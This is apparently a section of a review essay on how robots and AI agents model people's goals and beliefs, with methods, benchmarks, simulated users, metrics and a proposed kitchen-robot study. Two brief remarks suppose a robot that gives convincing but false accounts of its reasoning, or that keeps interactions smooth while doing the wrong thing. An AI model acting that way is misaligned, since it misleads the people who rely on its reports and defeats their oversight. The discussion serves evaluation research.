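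Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied a cooking game in which each player sees only nearby squares. Their agent predicts where an unseen partner is and what the partner will do. It also practises with simulated partners from an improved generator that better preserves the differences between partners. The table shows average scores in one kitchen, where Fictitious Co-Play scored 142.

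| Practice partners | Predictions the agent uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard generator | None | 163 |
| Standard generator | Actions and location | 183 |
| Improved generator | None | 182 |
| Improved generator | Actions | 211 |
| Improved generator | Location | 213 |
| Improved generator | Actions and location | 249 |

Predictions added 67 points with the improved generator and 20 with the standard one, a gain small enough to be chance. The predictions helped most with partners who were often out of sight. In a study with 66 people, the full agent scored higher than two rivals, and people ranked it first most often. Neither rival had the improved generator, so the study does not show how much the predictions contributed.

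In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) more directly compared agents with and without predictions of their partner's behaviour. They had a language model write if-then rules for playing Overcooked. For instance, if a soup is ready and the rules predict that the partner will deliver it, the agent starts on the next one. With simulated partners, this agent averaged 154 points across five kitchens and both player positions, compared with 145 for a version whose rules did not include the partner's likely behaviour. The 9-point difference is less than half the 20 points the game usually awards for a soup. Fictitious Co-Play averaged 109, so most of the agent's improvement over it did not come from predicting the partner.

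The version that acted on its predictions had the highest average in all five kitchens when working with people. With simulated partners, a version that used predictions only while writing the rules did as well, at 155. Zhang and colleagues suggest that acting on a prediction is less reliable when a partner is hard to interpret.

### Good teamwork on the wrong soup

In these games, the designers give both players the goal in advance, through training for the agent and instructions for the person. The agent has to work out how its partner will make soup, but not whether the partner wants soup. Success therefore shows that the agent can coordinate with a partner, not that it can learn what someone wants. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs "a known and fixed reward function" and is not designed to infer human preferences in general.

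*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how an agent can fail when a person wants something its practice partners did not. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup, so all the practice partners learn to make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts on tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils the plan, because it has practised with partners of every skill level but none that made tomato soup.

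The scoring can hide this problem. Ni and colleagues varied their simulated partners by giving each one random rewards for actions such as picking up plates or putting items on counters. The score shared by the agent and its partner counted only delivered soups. An agent could therefore do well by working around its partner's preferences without satisfying them.

The paper on tomato soup proposes adding practice partners with a wider range of preferences, including inefficient ones. An agent trained with them could learn to help with tomato soup without an explicit human model, much as ToMnet learned to predict characters without one. The distinction between coordinating with people and learning what they want would then become less clear. But someone has to think of the preferences first, just as the scouts' designers had to list four goals. Scouts that had practised with thousands of commanders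 on a single mission would be good at staying out of each other's way, but they would not have learned that their current commander cares about bombs.

### Helping without a model of the person

A robot without a human model can ask which soup the person wants and take the answer literally. Other methods rarely do better when there are only a few options and the person can name the one they want. Asking works less well for trade-offs that people find hard to put into words, such as how much time an inspection is worth.

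The robot can also try to give the person more control, whatever their goal is. *AvE* (2020) proposes this approach, in which the robot clears a path instead of carrying the person to a destination. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures the person's control, or empowerment, by how much their actions now reveal about what happens later:

empowerment = *I*(later state; person's action | what has happened so far)

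*I* stands for mutual information, which is zero if knowing the action doesn't help predict the later state. If Nadia is locked in a room, she stays there whatever she does, so her empowerment is zero. If the robot unlocks two doors to different rooms and she is equally likely to choose either, her empowerment rises to one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. The robot has helped her by unlocking the doors, even though it doesn't know where she wants to go.

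But if the robot has time to open only one door, this measure gives it no reason to pick the one she needs. This is consistent with the experiments in *AvE*, where inferring the goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct, but empowerment could help much more when the list was long or wrong.

Finally, the robot can act and then adjust if the person corrects it, which is close to what Jung means by repair. This suits actions that are easy to undo. The designers would still have to decide what counts as a successful repair, because a robot could learn to keep an interaction going smoothly and still make the wrong soup if the person is too polite to object.

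Even when the person does object, the correction may not change what the robot does later. If they take an onion out of its hand, a robot that responds only to that correction will pick up another onion for the next pot. To do better, it has to decide whether the person dislikes onions, is cooking for a guest who does, or only wanted to keep that one pot for tomatoes. Choosing between these requires some assumption about why people object, which is already a small human model.

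## Tests of these methods and what they can show

A complete test of a robot's assumptions about people would involve real people who have their own goals and are sometimes wrong about the situation, and a robot that has to act on what it infers. Most tests include only some of these elements.

| Type of test | What researchers usually measure | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | Probability given to the true goal, task score | The method works on people who behave as the simulation does |
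| Question-answering benchmarks | Share of correct answers about beliefs or goals | The program can work out a mental state from a description or video |
| Browser games | Estimated goal weights, task score, ratings | The method works with real people, usually on goals the experimenter assigned |
| Laboratory sessions with software agents | The same, and how people teach and react | The method works with people whom researchers can watch and interview |
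| Physical robots | The same, and errors in sensing and movement | The method still works when the robot sees and moves imperfectly |

Tests lower in the table usually, but not always, contain more of the real problem. Hellou and colleagues describe an experiment with two small humanoid robots. One wore either a transparent or an opaque blindfold while an experimenter moved a ladybird from one box to another, and the other had to say where its partner thought the ladybird was. The robots were physical, but the test involved no person's beliefs or wants. The scouts' browser game involved real people, so it was a better test of value alignment.

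### Simulated people who follow the robot's own rule

Simulation is popular because the experimenter knows the simulated person's true goal weights. But the test is circular if the experimenter programs that person with the same choice rule that the robot assumes, because the robot's human model is then correct by construction.

Suppose a robot assumes, as before, that a thorough commander approves 73 per cent of detours to inspect devices and a hurried one 27 per cent. If the experimenter uses the same rule to simulate a hurried commander, that commander approves about three detours out of ten. The robot's probability that the commander is thorough then falls from 50 per cent to 2 per cent, so the test succeeds. But a real hurried commander might approve nine out of ten to be polite, which would raise that probability to 99.97 per cent. No number of simulated trials would have revealed this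 problem.

Researchers can still use such a simulation to find programming errors, compare algorithms, and see how many answers a robot would need if its assumptions were true, but not to test whether those assumptions are true.

One partial remedy is to test a robot with simulated people it was not designed for. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant with each of eight simulated players and then tested every assistant with all eight. This can reveal whether an assistant helps only the kind of player it trained with, but not how it would respond to a habit of real players that all eight simulated players lack.

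Another remedy is to check the simulated person against recordings of real ones. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, did this for people who take over from a robot when it goes wrong. Simulations often assume that people step in when the robot's current action is much worse than the best one available. The researchers recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three tasks, and found that the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not people stepped in. What mattered was whether the robot had made progress over the preceding steps. Their replacement rule compares the value of the situation now with its value *k* steps ago:

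chance of stepping in = α if the value has risen by less than δ, and β otherwise

With this rule, a simulation ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real users. Two other rules, one based on bad actions and one on random timing, matched the user tests less closely. The exact match is unlikely to be luck, since six algorithms can be ranked in 720 ways. However, the researchers chose *k* and δ to fit their recordings, and the rule may not suit other tasks or people.

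A realistic simulated person isn't always the best training partner, though. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained robots with various simulated drivers and handover partners. Robots whose training partners more closely resembled recordings of people did not consistently perform better later. Some robots did better after training with partners who behaved differently from those in the test. The test partners were also simulated, so the study does not show which training would work best with real people. It suggests that researchers should judge a simulated person by its purpose, since one that trains a robot well may be a poor substitute for people in the final test.

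### Language models in the role of the user

Researchers increasingly have language models play the user, which avoids writing a choice rule by hand. The best evidence on how well this works comes from customer service, not robotics. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models as customers in 165 tasks. The models were too cooperative. They tended to give all the details at the start and seldom objected to mistakes, and the service agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76, while groups of people compared with each other scored about 93. More capable models were not reliably better at playing the user.

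A robot that learns from objections would learn too little from a simulated user who rarely objects. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The models were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Even a simulator that resembles real users may not be adequate, since *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) concludes that a simulator can score well on existing criteria without giving useful feedback about the agent.

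Simulated feedback is sometimes a good enough substitute for human feedback in tests. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), six or seven people per task rated the behaviour of simple simulated robots. Robots that learned from these ratings performed almost as well as robots that learned from simulated ratings, even though people often gave different ratings to behaviours that the task scored about equally. This result would be more surprising for a commander's priorities than for a task such as hopping forwards, where most people agree on what counts as good.

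### Answering questions about beliefs and acting on them

In many theory-of-mind benchmarks, a program reads a story or watches a video and answers a question about what someone believes or wants. AutoToM scored 81 per cent on tests of this kind. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the growing criticism that such scenarios are artificial and static, and make the program an onlooker. At the workshop whose papers Alon and colleagues collected, the psychologist Geoff Bird urged researchers to abandon inadequate tests and benchmarks.

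*Position* (2024), a critique of these benchmarks, distinguishes two kinds of theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is predicting or describing another agent's state of mind or behaviour, and functional theory of mind is adapting one's own actions to that agent. In simple games, language models could be good at either and poor at the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap". Nadia's robot had this gap when it reasoned correctly about the scissors but handed her the tape.

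Newer benchmarks therefore include actions. *MindPower* (2025) has a model watch a whole video and then propose how a robot should help, but nobody carries out the proposal. In *MindHelper*, the robot watches events as they happen and its actions change the simulated home.

*MindHelper* also shows how a summary score can mislead. Its overall timing score averages how often the robot steps in when someone needs help and how often it stays out of the way when nobody does. A robot that never acts scores 0 on the first and 100 on the second, for an average of 50, and one of the tested models did this. GPT-5.4 scored 55, only 5 points more than a robot that never acts would. The researchers' own program scored 68.

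In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks. Two or more software agents work in a simulated house, where each has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. In one failure, an agent knew which cabinet its partners needed but told them only after they had put the object on the wrong one. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agents what their partners knew. To rule out tasks that were too hard to carry out, they kept only those that agents could complete when everyone had all the information.

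On the hard set, seven language models answered 45 per cent of these questions correctly on average, but no model succeeded in all three attempts at any task. Gemini-Pro, the best at the questions, answered 63 per cent correctly and succeeded in 7 per cent of its attempts at the tasks.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built the set. They generated hard tasks mainly from examples that models had failed to complete, which made low task scores likely, while nothing similar lowered the scores on the questions. On the standard set, with slightly fewer such examples, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39 per cent of its attempts but answered only 28 per cent of the questions correctly. The results are therefore better evidence that the two abilities can differ within a model than that models always answer questions better than they complete tasks. Newer models have since overtaken those tested.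 The partners were also language models, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could work with people.

Neither kind of score shows that a robot acted because of what it inferred. Showing this requires a test like the replayed handovers, in which only the robot's belief changes.

### How few tests involve people

A review by McKinlay and colleagues found that most evaluations of value alignment rely on simulations or mathematical proofs, with a significant shortage of tests that involve both people and working systems. Most of the studies that did involve people modelled their values. Only two had people explore or work with a system to see whether it was aligned with them. The review covers papers up to November 2023 and mainly concerns social and ethical values, so it leaves out many experiments on goal weights. Those experiments do include people, but often only ten or twelve.

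The review also found no standard scenarios for comparing methods, because researchers usually invent a new simulation or reuse their own. McKinlay and colleagues think this is partly because good scenarios are hard to design. In one scenario they discuss, an agent has to learn to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it in a colleague's path, but hardly anyone would want it thrown there. A useful scenario needs goals on which reasonable people differ, because otherwise a robot with fixed goals would do as well as one that learned about each person.

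*Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) examined eight studies of theory of mind in robots, including the scouts' game and the study with the swapped toys. None reported how many interactions succeeded and failed, and none checked whether the robot's explanations matched its actual reasoning. A robot could therefore have given people a convincing but false account of its reasoning without the researchers noticing.

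The explanations may still have been true, and the scouts did plan with the weights they reported. Some of the paper's criteria are also rough. The paper counts any study with at least 100 participants as having tested whether explanations are robust and consistent, a standard only two studies met. But a study could have 1,000 participants and never check whether a robot gives similar explanations in similar situations.

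### How the measures come apart

When the experimenter knows the true goal, the most direct measure of learning is the probability that the robot gives to it.

A related measure is information gained per action. When four goals are equally likely, the robot's uncertainty is two bits, and an action that rules out two of the goals provides one bit. But if researchers measure only the fall in uncertainty, a robot that becomes sure of the wrong goal also seems to have learned a lot. Suppose one action raises the probability the robot gives a wrong goal from 25 to 97 per cent and leaves 1 per cent for each of the others. The robot's uncertainty falls by almost 1.8 bits, although the probability it gives the true goal has fallen from 25 to 1 per cent.

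For goal weights, many researchers report a rank correlation. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives the formula for the version of Kendall's correlation that allows for ties:

correlation = (*P* − *Q*) / √[(*P* + *Q* + *X*) × (*P* + *Q* + *Y*)]

*P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* the number they put in opposite orders. *X* and *Y* count the pairs that are tied in only one ranking or only the other. As with the scouts' scores, only the order counts, which can hide large errors. Suppose two groups of scouts learn these weights:

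| Goal | True weight | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs | 70% | 28% | 70% |
| Time | 15% | 26% | 9% |
| Exploration | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| Resources | 5% | 22% | 11% |
| Rank correlation with the true weights | | 1 | 0 |

Estimate A has a perfect score because all six pairs are in the right order. Estimate B has three pairs right and three wrong, so it scores zero. With the true weights, a detour that gains one unit on bombs and loses two on time is worth 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.40. Scouts with estimate B value it at 0.52 and propose it, while scouts with estimate A value it at −0.24 and walk past the bomb. Scouts with estimate B would also wrongly propose some detours, such as one that gains two units of gold and loses one of time, but the commander would lose only 0.05 in value, and scouts with estimate A would make the same mistake.

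Researchers can instead compare the weights using a measure based on the angle between them, which equals 1 when the proportions are identical. Here it gives 0.74 for A and 0.99 for B, which is much more sensible. But Wilde and Alonso-Mora (*Do we use the Right Measure?*, 2023) prove that even a score very close to 1 does not limit how much reward the robot could lose. A tiny change in the weights can switch a planner to a very different route. In their simulations of three robot tasks, the correlation between this measure and the share of the best possible reward that the robot earned averaged only 0.41 to 0.45.

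Measuring the reward directly avoids this problem, but the result applies only to the task tested. A robot that has learned to carry dishes well in one kitchen may do badly in another where the routes are different. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found that reward in one setting predicted reward in another fairly well for a robot serving drinks (a correlation of 0.80) but much less well for navigation and driving (0.44 and 0.48). A robot can also judge whole performances well but single steps badly, as one method did in *LEMUR* (2026) with a simulated hopping robot. Scouts with this weakness could choose the better of two missions but misjudge a particular detour.

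Whether a task counts as successful depends on who defines success. In the customer-service study, Zhou and colleagues found that the automatic score, which was based on whether the final database was exactly right, was largely unrelated to how people rated the service. A high score may also reflect only good coordination, as in the cooking games where both players already had the same goal.

The person's understanding of the robot matters partly because people teach more efficiently when they can see what the robot has not yet understood, as *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* argues. Asking people to predict the robot's next choice measures their understanding better than asking whether they feel they understand the robot.

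Trust is the easiest of these to misread, because more trust is not always better. Someone who accepts 90 per cent of a robot's good recommendations and 90 per cent of its bad ones trusts it a great deal but is not telling good advice from bad. Researchers can detect this only if the robot sometimes gives bad advice during the study.

### A decisive study

To test whether modelling a person's beliefs helps a robot learn what they want, researchers could have a physical robot tidy a kitchen and prepare simple meals with its owner in four weekly sessions. Participants would bring their own priorities, such as speed, neatness, avoiding waste and doing some of the work themselves. Before the first session and after the last, they would choose between pairs of videos of the robot working. The robot would never see these choices, so researchers could test whether the weights it had estimated for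 each person's priorities predict the choices. They could also compare the earlier and later choices to check whether people's priorities had changed.

The main test would compare two versions of the same learner, with the same sensors, starting probabilities and list of goals. One would track what the person believes about where things are, and the other would assume that the person has all the information the robot has. The researchers would tune both versions with equal care. Neither version would mention moved objects in the first two sessions, so any difference would come from how they learn, not from what they say. A third version would simply ask people about their priorities at the start and use the answers.

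In every session, an assistant would move some objects while the person was watching and others while they were out of the room. The belief model should help only when the person missed the move. If a robot with the model outperformed one without it by just as much when the person had seen every move, something other than belief tracking would be responsible.

The researchers would also ask each person beforehand what matters to them, and leave one important goal off the robot's list. For someone with a sleeping baby, the missing goal might be keeping the house quiet. If that person objected to a noisy blender, a poor learner would conclude that they dislike smoothies, while a good one would become less sure of its explanation and ask.

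Researchers would test the claim that such robots need little data by checking the predictions after 5, 10, 20 and 40 of the person's actions, and by reporting any data from other people used to set the starting probabilities. They would also replay saved moments, changing only the robot's record of the person's beliefs, to see whether that record affects what the robot does.

The study would need about 64 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions. With three versions, that is 192 people and 768 sessions, which is a lot for a physical robot. Comparing the two main versions would take only about 34 people if each person tried both, but they might carry habits from teaching the first robot over to the second.

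If the two learners did equally well even when people had missed a move, tracking beliefs would not be worth the extra computing in this kitchen. If the version that asked people their priorities at the start did as well as both learners, the robot would not need to infer them from behaviour. That result might not apply to a commander, who may have no time to answer questions and whose priorities can change halfway through a mission.
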